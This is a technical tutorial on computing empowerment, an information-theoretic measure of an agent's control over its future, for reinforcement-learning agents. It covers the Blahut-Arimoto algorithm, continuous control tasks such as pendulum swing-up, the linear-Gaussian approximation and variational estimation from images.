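| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| 4 | 0.584 | 0.416 | 0.336 | 0.301 | 0.322 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

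The robot's empowerment is therefore $\log_2 1.25$, or about 0.322 bits. The best source distribution assigns "push" a lower probability than "wait" because each push adds noise.

The logarithm in step 3 and the power in step 4 must have the same base. Salge and colleagues state that they use base-2 logarithms but write the update with $\exp$, which requires natural logarithms. Combining the two gives 0.552 instead of 0.536 at the first update. The door example still settles at 0.6, because equal scores leave the probabilities unchanged in any base, but the steps are about 44% too long. If somebody leaves the light switch on nine times out of ten, a correct update moves it to even odds in one step, while the mismatched update overshoots and leaves it on only 27% of the time.

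The starting distribution also has to give every action a nonzero probability, because step 4 multiplies probabilities and an action that starts at zero stays at zero. If "push" started at zero, the algorithm would return 0 bits even though the robot can sometimes open the door.

### When to stop

With a tolerance of 0.001 bits, the door calculation stops after the fourth update. The estimate is then within 0.0003 bits of the true capacity, but the probability of "wait" is still 0.584 instead of 0.6. A small change between updates does not guarantee a small error. It is safer to check the gap between the average score and the highest score, because the capacity always lies between them. After four updates, they are 0.322 and 0.336 bits.

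*Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) proves that no computable stopping rule can guarantee, for channels in general, that a calculated source distribution is close to an optimal one. This matters little for calculating a state's empowerment, but more for identifying the actions that produce it.

The algorithm usually converges quickly. *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the error shrinks exponentially for many channels and more slowly for some. In the door example, each update removes roughly 60% of the remaining error, measured in bits.

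### What a fraction of a bit means

A capacity of 0.322 bits is the average amount an observer learns about the robot's action from seeing the outcome. It does not mean that the robot succeeds 32% of the time, since a push opens the door half the time whatever the source distribution. If an observer knows that the robot waits with probability 0.6 and pushes with probability 0.4, what they learn from one attempt depends on whether the door opens. One time in five the door is open, so the robot must have pushed, and the observer gains 0.971 bits. Otherwise the door is shut, the probability that the robot waited rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and the observer gains only 0.160 bits. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the two gains average 0.322 bits.

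By Shannon's theory, if somebody shut the door after each attempt, a robot could use a suitable code to send a message over a long series of attempts at any rate below the capacity of 0.322 bits per attempt, with as small a chance of error as it liked. A robot with only one attempt cannot use such a code. Its empowerment can still be compared with that in other situations, but does not guarantee that the robot can reliably produce any particular result.

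A longer horizon can make up for some of the noise. If the door stays open once opened, pushing twice opens it three times out of four, and two-step empowerment is 0.558 bits. The algorithm then splits almost all the probability between waiting twice and pushing twice. The probabilities of the two sequences with only one push shrink towards zero, because one push opens the door less reliably than two.

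### Noise, surprise and control

Randomness in the world does not add to empowerment. If the noisy television from earlier shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns of static at each moment, the picture has an entropy of 10 bits. But every action scores 0 in step 3, so the agent's empowerment is 0.

The same screen scores very differently under a reward for surprise. One common form is $-\log_2 p(s)$, which gives less probable observations a larger reward. The static would give 10 bits at every step, even to an agent that knew the static's probabilities perfectly, while waiting at the door would give zero. An agent with this reward could watch static indefinitely. Schmidhuber's curiosity reward avoids this problem because the agent can't learn anything from static.

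If the agent gets a switch that turns the screen black, its empowerment rises to 1 bit, because it can choose between a black screen and a screen of static. Its empowerment would still be 1 bit if the static had a million patterns instead of 1,024.

Noise can also lower empowerment without reducing the number of moves available. In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv placed a player on top of a wall between two rooms. The player could drop into either room but could not climb back. Their algorithm chose two moves while estimating the player's options over the following two. Without noise, it chose the east room in 51.8% of 1,000 runs and the west room in the rest. They then made the east room unpredictable by switching around all four directions there in half the runs, so that "north" could move the player south. The algorithm now chose the west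 room every time. A comparison algorithm that maximised the number of reachable places hardly changed its choices, since the player could still make as many moves in either room.

In the middle of the east room, a single move can have four results, but each command leads to either of two with equal probability. The one-step empowerment there is 1 bit, half its value without the switching. The player can reach 1 bit by using only "north" and "east" equally often, because "north" leads north or south and "east" leads east or west, so their results never overlap. Using all four commands equally often also gives 1 bit, so the best source distribution need not be unique.

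The lost bit reflects the player's ignorance of what its commands do more than any weakness in its moves. Each command always has the same effect within a run, so a player that tried one move could work out what the others do, but the open-loop calculation doesn't account for this learning.

### The cost of looking ahead

Computing empowerment this way requires the outcome probabilities of every action sequence. With $|A|$ actions and a horizon of $n$ steps, there are $|A|^n$ sequences. The table compares this number with the number of cells an agent can reach on an open grid, where it can move in four directions or stay put.

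| Horizon (steps) | Action sequences | Reachable cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 |
| 15 | 30,517,578,125 | 481 |

At ten steps, a full table of sequences against cells has more than two billion entries, and each update of the algorithm goes through all of them. The number of updates is a smaller problem. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (2024) gives the standard bound on the total work, which is proportional to $m\,r\,\log(m)/\varepsilon$ for $m$ inputs, $r$ outputs and an error of $\varepsilon$. The number of updates accounts for the factor $\log(m)/\varepsilon$, and each extra step multiplies $m$ by the number of actions but adds only a constant to $\log(m)$.

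Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, ran into this limit in a grid of only 5 by 5 cells. Their agent had five actions and needed food, which might be present in two opposite corners. They calculated empowerment for each combination of position, energy level and belief about the food, roughly 94,000 in all. At a horizon of five steps, each calculation covered 3,125 action sequences and typically took 50 updates to reach a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. They did not try ten steps because it would have taken too much computation.

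The short horizon affected their results. The two food sources are eight steps apart, so an agent at one could not take the other into account and stayed near the first. The agents that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with had an effective horizon of about 100 steps. The comparison therefore reflects the amount of computation empowerment requires as much as the behaviour it favours.

### Keeping only some of the sequences

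Most of the sequences in a long list are redundant. Moving north and then west leads to the same cell as moving west and then north. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2011), in *Impoverished Empowerment*, proposed keeping a small set of sequences and building longer ones from it. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute empowerment over a short horizon, typically fewer than six steps, and record the source distribution.
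2. Sort the sequences into a fixed number of groups with similar outcomes. They used the information bottleneck, a method that compresses one variable while preserving what it reveals about another.
3. Keep the sequence that best represents each group and discard the rest.
4. Extend each sequence that remains by another short stretch, and repeat the selection.

The method was tested in grid worlds with walls, where the agent could move in four directions and sensed only its position. With three steps, there were 64 action sequences and 16 possible end states. Limited to 16 sequences, the method found one for each end state, so the agent lost no empowerment. Limited to 12, it dropped the four end states that the most sequences could reach. In another test, it kept 4 of the 4,096 six-step sequences, and each led to a cell that no other sequence reached.

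A little noise improved the selection of sequences. Without noise, the method treated neighbouring cells as just as distinct as cells in different rooms, so it did not always spread its four sequences over the four rooms of one test world. Anthony and colleagues then gave each move a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one. Sequences that ended close together now had overlapping outcomes, so the method favoured sequences that ended farther apart.

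For a 15-step horizon, they extended the sequences in three rounds of five steps and kept 16 after each round. This reduced the number of sequences to search from $4^{15}$ (about 1.07 billion) to 33,792. The final set still reached the farthest cells in all four compass directions.

This saving makes the result a poor way to compare states. Sixteen sequences can carry at most 4 bits, and many states would reach that limit. The agent's full 15-step empowerment on an open grid is 8 bits, because it can end in 256 different cells. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up measuring the desirability of states in favour of picking out useful patterns of action. Their evidence that the patterns are useful consists mainly of example paths through small grids.

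A milder version keeps one sequence for each state reached and extends it one step at a time. In a deterministic world, this loses nothing if the agent senses the full state, because how it reached a state doesn't affect what it can do next. The amount of computation then grows with the number of states instead of the number of sequences. In their later paper on games, Anthony and colleagues used this shortcut in a Sokoban-based puzzle with three boxes stuck in side rooms. The player had about 268 million possible 14-step sequences, which led to only 229 different states.

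They also replaced noise with a second horizon, grouping sequences by how much their possible futures overlapped over a few further steps. The player had no stated goal and could keep four sequences. Over 100 runs, its selections recovered the three boxes as far as 14 steps allowed in 81%, 43% and 69% of cases. In a chase game based on Pac-Man, lengthening the first horizon from one to four steps did not help the player survive without a second horizon, because the calculation treated being caught by the ghosts as just another reachable state. A second horizon of even one step improved survival, because a captured player can no longer affect anything. However, the algorithm lists every continuation within the second horizon, so the amount of computation again grows exponentially.

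## Continuous systems and the swinging pendulum

The calculations so far relied on finite lists of actions and outcomes. A motor-driven pendulum has no such lists, because its angle, its speed and the motor's torque can each take any value within a range. The definition of empowerment still applies, with integrals in place of sums, but it needs two assumptions that a grid world does not, about how much noise affects the outcomes and how strong the actions can be.

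### Why perfect precision gives infinite empowerment

Suppose an agent can place itself anywhere on a rail one metre long. If it senses its position to the nearest millimetre, it can distinguish about 1,000 positions, which gives 9.97 bits of empowerment. A sensor accurate to the nearest micrometre gives 19.93 bits, and each further thousandfold improvement adds 9.97. With perfect placement and a perfect sensor, empowerment has no upper limit, because the agent could store any amount of text in the decimal places of a single position and read it back.

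The formulas give the same answer. The continuous counterpart of entropy is differential entropy:

$$h(X) = -\int p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)\,dx$$

A variable spread evenly over an interval of width $w$ has a differential entropy of $\log_2 w$. This is 0 when $w = 1$, negative when $w < 1$, and approaches minus infinity as the interval shrinks to a point. If the sensed position always equals the chosen one, then $h(S \mid A) = -\infty$, and the mutual information $I(A;S) = h(S) - h(S \mid A)$ is infinite.

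Noise removes the infinity only if the actions also have a limit. On an endless rail, an agent with a poor sensor could choose positions so far apart that it never confused them. Salge and colleagues therefore limit the average squared strength of the actions, which engineers call the power $P$. If the sensor reading is the action plus Gaussian noise of variance $N$, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

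The capacity is half a bit when the power equals the noise, and 2 bits when the power is fifteen times the noise. It grows without limit as the noise approaches zero or the power increases.

Simulated systems have a version of this problem even when the agent has only a few actions. Suppose an agent chooses one of five torques three times in a row, so it has 125 possible sequences. Because the computer stores angles to many decimal places, almost every sequence ends in a slightly different state. Without noise, the agent would have close to $\log_2 125 = 6.97$ bits of empowerment whatever state it started in.

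Jung and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the simulated outcomes for this reason, and interpret it as the limited resolution of the agent's sensors or motors. If the noise is too small, all states again score close to the maximum. If it is too large, the agent cannot distinguish the effects of its actions in any state. They chose the noise, the horizon and the time step for each task by trial and error, and did not fully analyze how the three interact. Empowerment values in a continuous system therefore depend partly on the resolution its designer chose.

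### Dividing the line into bins

The simplest way to get back to a finite list of outcomes is to divide each variable into bins and treat all values in a bin as the same. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv computed a pendulum's empowerment this way in 2008.

Binning can make equivalent positions appear to differ in empowerment. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the designer rounds its position to the nearest integer. From 1.5 the agent can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it appears to have 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it appears to have none. The line is the same everywhere, yet an agent seeking higher estimated empowerment would head for the halfway points between integers. The difference would be real only if the agent's own sensor rounded in this way.

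Narrower bins make such artefacts smaller but require more data. Suppose two actions have the same noisy effect and the designer tries each once. If the bins are very narrow, the two readings will almost certainly fall into different bins, and the calculation will show 1 bit of control that the agent does not have. If this happens for every action, every state will appear to have the same maximum empowerment. Designers can also fit the bins to the data, so that each holds about the same number of readings. Salge and colleagues warn that the bins must then stay the same for every state, because empowerment values calculated with different bins are not comparable.

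### Sampling the outcomes

Jung and colleagues avoided binning the outcomes, although they still needed a finite set of actions. They assumed that each action sequence leads to a Gaussian distribution of end states with a known mean and spread. If an agent has two actions whose means are two standard deviations apart, the distributions overlap and the agent's empowerment is about 0.49 bits. Empowerment approaches 1 bit as the means move farther apart.

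For continuous outcomes, the score that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives each action is an integral over all possible end states, which usually has no exact solution. Jung and colleagues estimate it by the Monte Carlo method, which replaces an integral with an average over random samples. They draw $N$ end states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ from the distribution for action sequence $a$ and compute

$$d(a) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log_2 \frac{p(s_j \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s_j \mid a')}$$

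The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

The method is slow because it compares every sample from every sequence with every other sequence. The work per update is proportional to the number of samples times the square of the number of sequences. With 125 sequences and 200 samples each, an update involves about 3.1 million terms, and adding one more step to the sequences, with five possible torques, multiplies this by 25. Jung and colleagues looked further ahead in two of their tasks by holding each action for four simulation steps. Salge and colleagues report that the computations still had to run in advance, which rules the method out for a robot that must react in real time.

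### The greedy rule

A score for each state is not yet a rule for acting. Nor is the source distribution, as Zhao, Lu and colleagues stress in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020). The simplest choice is the greedy rule, which takes the action whose next state has the highest expected empowerment:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\mathcal{E}(s')$$

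In a continuous system, an agent cannot evaluate every possible action or average over every next state. It has to try a few candidates, such as full torque in either direction and no torque, and may miss a better torque in between.

Jung and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m. The motor's maximum torque was 5 newton metres, but holding the pendulum horizontally takes 9.81. The motor can therefore hold it still only up to about 31 degrees from straight down. To get it upright, the controller has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Control engineers usually give the controller the explicit goal of getting the pendulum upright.

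The agent instead chose among five torques by the greedy rule, using three-step empowerment. It swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. Jung and colleagues compared this with dynamic programming, which computes the best action for every state, here by minimizing an explicit penalty for time spent away from the upright position. The two controllers behaved almost identically, although the greedy one had no information about the goal.

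Later work removed the restriction to a few torques. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) reports that a learned policy with continuous torque also reliably swings the pendulum up.

### Bicycle and acrobot

The bicycle in the second task moves at a constant 10 km/h and counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees. At each step the rider can shift 2 cm to either side, turn the handlebar either way or do nothing. Jung and colleagues started it at leans of up to 10 degrees and with roll rates of up to 30 degrees per second. The greedy rule kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of these starts, and in many of the remaining cases no rider could have saved it. In one case the bicycle recovered from a roll to one side but not from the mirror-image roll to the other, because of a sampling error that disappeared with more samples.

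The agent avoids falling because the bicycle model makes falls permanent. After a fall, every action leaves the bicycle lying where it is, so the agent's empowerment is zero. The agent needs no penalty for falling, but by making falls permanent, the designer has still marked the fallen state as one to avoid.

The acrobot is a double pendulum that resembles a gymnast on a high bar. It has a motor at the hips but none at the hands, and its hardest standard task is to swing up into a handstand and stay there. The greedy rule with five-step empowerment swung the acrobot up and kept it balanced.

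The acrobot's balancing relied on a controller designed for the handstand. Two of its three actions were full torque in either direction, which is too crude for balancing. The third was a "balance" action, the controller that Jung and colleagues had designed. It works only very close to the handstand and cannot swing the acrobot up, so the greedy rule produced the swing-up. The extra action may also have made the handstand more attractive to the greedy rule by raising empowerment there. Far from the handstand, it hits the torque limits and duplicates one of the other two actions, so it adds new outcomes mainly near the handstand.

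### Learning the pendulum's dynamics

In these tests the agent started with a model of how its body would respond to each action. Jung and colleagues also ran the pendulum without giving the agent this model. The agent instead learned one from the movements it had observed, using Gaussian process regression, which predicts the next state along with a margin of uncertainty. It then computed empowerment from the learned model. When the prediction for an action was uncertain, the agent raised that action's score towards the maximum possible empowerment, so it tried unfamiliar actions until their effects became predictable.

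They compared this agent with R-MAX, a standard learning algorithm that received the explicit cost and explored a grid of states. The empowerment-driven agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps each, while R-MAX took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how fine its grid was. R-MAX did somewhat better in the end, with a cost of about 56 compared with about 78.

The difference in speed is weak evidence about empowerment itself. R-MAX had to learn the cost function as well as the dynamics, and its grid kept it from generalising between cells, whereas the Gaussian processes could generalise after a few samples. Also, the empowerment agent's exploration came from a bonus for uncertainty that Jung and colleagues had added to the empowerment score. The experiment does show that this agent can find the upright position without exploring everywhere. It reached the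 goal region after about 250 steps.

### Why the pendulum ends upright and a maze robot can get stuck

A small push has a larger effect on an upright pendulum than on a hanging one. For small deviations $\theta$, gravity accelerates the pendulum away from the upright position at a rate of $(g/l)\,\theta$, but pulls it back towards the hanging position at the same rate. Half a second after a brief push, the deviation is proportional to $\sinh(\omega t)$ in the first case and $\sin(\omega t)$ in the second, where $\omega = \sqrt{g/l}$. For a pendulum one metre long, the push has moved the upright pendulum about 2.3 times as far. If the sensor is equally noisy in both positions, this adds up to 1.2 bits of empowerment. (The figures are an illustration and ignore friction.)

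The greedy controller looks only at the next state, yet it can still bring the pendulum to the upright position, where empowerment is high. Salge and colleagues found that on the way up, the pendulum passes through regions with less empowerment than those it has just left, even though the controller always picks the available next state with the most empowerment. This happens because a moving pendulum cannot stay where it is, so sometimes every available next state is worse than the current one. Its momentum carries it through the low region, and the controller then leads it to higher values on the other side.

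A robot in a maze can get stuck because it can stand still. Suppose it uses two-step empowerment and stands at a crossroads of four long, narrow corridors, one of which leads to a large hall. It can reach 9 cells from the crossroads but only 7 from the first cell of any corridor, so the greedy rule keeps it where it is. The crossroads is a local maximum with 3.17 bits of empowerment, while the middle of the hall, from which the robot could reach 13 cells, has 3.70.

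When Salge and colleagues wrote, nobody had worked out which systems allow the greedy rule to find the global maximum. They cautiously guessed that systems with momentum are good candidates. Jung and colleagues point to smoothness, because empowerment changes gradually in a smooth system, so its slope near the agent can indicate a distant maximum.

### The linear-Gaussian method

*Approximation of empowerment in the continuous domain* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2012) introduced a much faster way to calculate empowerment. The method approximates the system as linear around the current state, which turns the calculation into a problem that communications engineers had already solved. The derivation has four steps.

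**Linearise.** Let $a$ be the list of all the motor commands over the horizon. For small commands, the change in the final sensor reading is roughly proportional to them:

$$s = T a + z$$

The matrix $T$ contains the sensitivity of each sensor reading to each command, and $z$ is Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $K$. We can omit any constant shift in $s$ because it carries no information. The power limit is $E\,\lVert a\rVert^2 \le P$.

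**Whiten the noise.** Some sensors are noisier than others, and their errors may be correlated. Multiplying both sides by $K^{-1/2}$ rescales the readings so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations:

$$\tilde{s} = G a + \tilde{z}, \qquad G = K^{-1/2}\,T$$

This step is reversible, so it does not change the mutual information. For example, a command that turns the pendulum by 0.2 radians has a gain of 2 if the noise in the angle has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. If there were no noise in a direction that the commands can affect, the matrix $K$ would have no inverse and the capacity would be infinite.

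**Separate the directions.** The singular value decomposition writes $G$ as $U \Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate and $\Sigma$ only stretches. If one measures the commands and the readings along the rotated axes, the system splits into independent channels:

$$y_i = \sigma_i\, b_i + z_i$$

Each $b_i$ is a combination of motor commands, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is its gain. Rotation leaves the total power and the noise unchanged. If combination $i$ receives power $P_i$, its signal arrives with variance $\sigma_i^2 P_i$, because multiplying a variable by $\sigma_i$ multiplies its variance by $\sigma_i^2$. The noise has variance 1, so the formula for a single channel gives a total of

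$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P}\; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \sigma_i^2 P_i\right)$$

**Share out the power.** More power in one channel brings diminishing returns. The best division therefore gives power to the channel with the highest gain until a little more would be worth just as much in the next one, and from there on supplies both. The solution is

$$P_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \mu - \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

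where one chooses $\mu$ so that the powers add up to $P$. Engineers call this water-filling. The values $1/\sigma_i^2$ are like an uneven floor, the power is the water poured over it, and $\mu$ is the water level. Channels whose floor lies above the water get no power.

The capacity formula in Salge and colleagues' 2013 chapter has $\sigma_i$ where it should have $\sigma_i^2$. The square follows from the chapter's preceding equation, which multiplies each signal by its singular value. Using the printed formula gives wrong values and sometimes a wrong ranking of states, as the example below shows.

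The slowest part of the method is the singular value decomposition, which is quick for matrices of this size. The method gains this speed by assuming that the system is linear over the whole range of the commands. A longer time step covers more of the future but makes this assumption less accurate. The method also smooths out sudden gains in control, such as when the agent reaches a box it can push.

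The power limit is also a simplification, because it restricts the average squared command, whereas a real motor has a fixed maximum torque. Salge and colleagues used it because it makes the problem solvable, and they knew of no direct method for handling fixed limits with several correlated sensors.

### How a stronger motor changes the ranking

Which of two states has more empowerment can depend on how much power the agent has. Suppose that in state A the squared gains are 4 and 1, so the agent has one strong and one weak direction of control. In state B both squared gains are 2.5. Water-filling gives these values:

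| Total power | Division of power in A | Empowerment in A (bits) | Empowerment in B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.875 and 0.125 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.375 and 0.625 | 1.70 | 1.81 |

In B the agent always divides its power equally. A weak agent is better off in A, where it can put all its power into the strong direction. As the agent's power grows, adding more to that direction gains less and less, so having two good directions becomes more valuable. B overtakes A at a power of exactly 1. With the unsquared formula this would happen at about 0.73, so for any power between 0.73 and 1 it would wrongly rank B above A.

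Salge and colleagues found the same kind of inversion in the pendulum. With a weak motor, the hanging position has low empowerment. With a time step of 0.7 and increasing power, a ridge of locally maximal empowerment appears around the hanging position, and the greedy rule can leave the pendulum there. The upright position still has high empowerment, but to reach it the pendulum would have to pass through states with lower empowerment, and at rest it has no momentum to carry it through them. Other settings made the pendulum swing back and forth indefinitely.

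Salge and colleagues interpret this as the behaviour of an agent that can stay at the bottom because its motor is strong enough to reach all the relevant states from there. A weak motor needs the instability of the upright position to amplify its effects. Maximising empowerment therefore produces an upright pendulum only if the motor is weak enough, and a designer who wanted that result would have to choose the power and the time step accordingly.

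### Empowerment and sensitivity

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, showed for weak controls in general that empowerment depends on how sensitive a system is to its agent's actions. They follow the effect of one small action through time. An action at step $r$ changes the state a little, and each later step then stretches, shrinks or turns that change. The effect on the state at step $s$ is a product of matrices:

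$$\frac{\partial x_s}{\partial a_r} = J_{s-1}\,J_{s-2}\cdots J_{r+1}\;g(x_r)$$

Here $g(x_r)$ is the action's immediate effect, and each Jacobian matrix $J$ gives the effect of a small change in one state on the next. Placing these products side by side for all the actions gives a sensitivity matrix, which takes the place of $T$ in the linear-Gaussian method. Its singular values and the available power determine the empowerment. (The paper also prints these values unsquared.)

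This makes long action sequences manageable. Tiomkin and colleagues looked half a second ahead in steps of a thousandth of a second, so each sequence had 500 torques. Even with only five torques to choose from at each step, the number of possible sequences would have 350 digits. By contrast, the sensitivity matrix for the pendulum's final angle and speed has 1,000 entries and at most two singular values.

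The same matrix connects empowerment to other measures. Lyapunov exponents, used to study chaos, are the long-run rates at which small disturbances grow. Tiomkin and colleagues define a controlled version that includes only disturbances the agent can cause, and obtain it by considering a single action and a distant final state. Considering the whole path after the action, instead of only the final state, gives a measure close to causal entropic forcing, a principle by which a system acts to maximise the entropy of its future paths. Their version, however, counts only the variety that the agent's action produces and leaves out random variation.

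With all three measures, an agent using the greedy rule swung up a pendulum with a maximum torque of 1 newton metre. In each case the agent first applied full torque and built up energy. The pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and about 10 seconds with each of the other two. The agent then needed only very small torques to keep it there.

The method also worked on two harder systems. In the first, a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, as in the acrobot, the agent brought both links upright and balanced them. Jung and colleagues had needed a purpose-built balance action for this, but here the agent controlled only an ordinary torque. In the second, the agent pushed a cart to swing up a pole hinged to it. All of these tests were simulations in which the agent knew the equations of motion, and the results for the two harder systems are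 only example runs.

Empowerment's link with sensitivity also depends on where the noise enters. If all the noise came from the motor, an unstable position would amplify it along with the agent's own pushes. The ratio between the two would hardly change, so the upright position would lose much of its advantage. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore add noise to the final observation, where the instability does not amplify it, and they call this essential for comparing states.

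Sensitivity explains why empowerment does so well on these tasks. Engineers use the upright pendulum and the handstand as test problems because they are unstable, and when the motor is weak, small actions also have their largest effects at unstable positions. The goal is therefore also the state of maximum empowerment. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this would not hold if the task were to keep the pendulum at an oblique angle. An agent maximising its empowerment would swing past that angle on its way to the top.

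## Estimating empowerment from experience

The methods described so far need a channel, either given in advance or learned as an explicit model. A robot that sees through a camera rarely has one. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take $2^{400}$ different values, a number with 121 digits, which is too many to tabulate the probability of each image after each action. But the robot can act, record what it saw before and after, and estimate its empowerment from these records.

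### Recovering the action from its result

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can measure how well an outcome identifies the action that led to it instead of how well the action predicts the outcome:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

The first term is the entropy of the source distribution, which the agent knows because it chooses the actions. The second depends on $p(a \mid s', s)$, the probability that action $a$ was the one that led from $s$ to $s'$. This is unknown, so one trains a neural network, the decoder, to approximate it with a distribution $q(a \mid s', s)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm gives

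$$-H(A \mid S', s) = E\big[\log_2 p(a \mid s', s)\big] = E\big[\log_2 q(a \mid s', s)\big] + E\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid s', s)}{q(a \mid s', s)}\right]$$

The last term is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the decoder is exactly right. Leaving it out therefore gives a lower bound:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + E\big[\log_2 q(a \mid s', s)\big]$$

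This is the variational lower bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov derived for communication channels in general.

Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability among four actions whose outcomes are perfectly distinguishable. The source entropy and the mutual information are both 2 bits. If the decoder always gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, the bound is $2 + \log_2 0.9$, or about 1.85 bits. The divergence accounts for the 0.15-bit gap. At a probability of 0.5 the bound is 1 bit, and at 0.25, which is chance, it is 0. Below 0.25 the bound is negative. Mutual information can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a sign of a bad decoder.

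The bound depends on the transition probabilities only through an average over outcomes, which the agent can estimate from its own experience without knowing the probabilities. The agent trains the decoder by ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded action as the correct answer, and each improvement in the decoder tightens the bound. The agent can also raise the bound towards the channel capacity by adjusting its source distribution. An estimate can therefore be too low because the decoder is poor or because the agent is not choosing its actions in the best proportions.

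Belikov explains that it is usually harder to train a network to predict the next state instead. In a grid, only one action takes an agent from a cell to a given neighbour, but an agent in the middle of the grid has four possible next cells. A simple predictor would forecast a position somewhere between them.

### Learning empowerment from images

Mohamed and Rezende first used this bound to estimate empowerment with deep neural networks in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The decoder receives the compressed images from the start and end of a five-step sequence and assigns probabilities to the five actions one after another.

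Two more outputs handle the maximum in the definition. For a fixed decoder, the best source distribution has a known form:

$$\omega(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad u(s,a) = E\big[\ln q(a \mid s', s)\big]$$

Here $a$ is a whole sequence of actions, $\beta$ is a constant that limits how spread out the source may be, and $Z(s)$ is the total we divide by to make the probabilities sum to one. The estimated empowerment is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s)$. In the example with four actions and $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$, and its base-2 logarithm is again 1.85 bits.

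Computing $Z$ by summing over every possible sequence would again take exponential time. Mohamed and Rezende therefore train a source network for the probabilities and an empowerment network for $\ln Z$, so that together they reproduce the decoder's log-probabilities. After training, estimating the empowerment of a new image takes a single pass through the empowerment network. Computation grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

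They also work out that, in a deterministic world, the best source gives each sequence a probability inversely proportional to the number of sequences that end in the same state. On the open grid, each of the 221 five-step sequences that return to the start would get 1/221 of the probability of the one sequence that goes five cells east.

Mohamed and Rezende tested the estimates in grid worlds with at most 400 states, small enough to compute exact empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The estimated and exact maps looked the same, with the highest values in the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors between two rooms. For the two rooms, they report a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values but an $R^2$ of 0.90. Both figures can hold if the estimates are off by a constant amount or factor, which would not affect an agent that only compares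 neighbouring states.

The next experiments used the greedy rule in worlds too large for the exact calculation. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall across the entrance to a corridor and survived. In another world, a locked door separated two rooms, and empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, then near the door. In a continuous simulation, the agent learned to roll away from a predator. These are illustrated runs without success rates, so they show what the method can produce but not how reliably.

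Mohamed and Rezende add that an agent working from pixels avoids having to choose a state representation, because it takes account of every object in view. This solves the problem of the unsensed box, but using a camera is still a choice of sensor, and its images leave out whatever is hidden from view.

### From action sequences to skills

The 2015 method is open-loop, so in noisy worlds it has the weakness described earlier. Gregor and colleagues removed it a year later by changing the input of the channel. Instead of a list of actions, the agent picks a code $z$ and then follows a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ that can react to everything it sees on the way. A policy selected by a code in this way is a skill (Gregor and colleagues call it an option). The bound has the same form as before, with the code in place of the action:

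$$I(Z;S_f \mid s_0) \;\ge\; H(Z \mid s_0) + E\big[\log_2 q(z \mid s_0, s_f)\big]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $s_f$ the state in which the skill ends.

With action sequences, the world alone determines the channel. With skills, the channel also depends on the policy, so the agent has to learn the policy too. At first, all codes produce much the same behaviour. Gregor and colleagues' first algorithm trains three things together: a source that picks the code, a policy that carries it out, and a decoder that identifies the code from the start and end states. At the end of each attempt, the policy receives the reward $\log_2 q(z \mid s_0, s_f) - \log_2 p(z \mid s_0)$. This reward is higher when the policy ends in states that other codes rarely reach, so the codes come to represent different destinations.

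In one experiment, an agent in a grid world had 30 equally likely codes, and a random push followed 20% of its moves. The codes spread over different, compact areas of the grid. The method was hard to train beyond such small cases. It failed when neural networks replaced a simple linear policy, because the reward kept changing as the decoder learned. It worked again only when training alternated between the policy, with the reward held fixed, and the decoder, with the policy held fixed. With a continuous range of codes, only some runs succeeded.

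The second problem was exploration. When the agent reaches a place for the first time, the decoder has not been trained on it and probably predicts the wrong code. The reward is then low, so the policy learns to avoid places that could have given it new skills. An estimate from such an agent may reflect only the region it has already explored.

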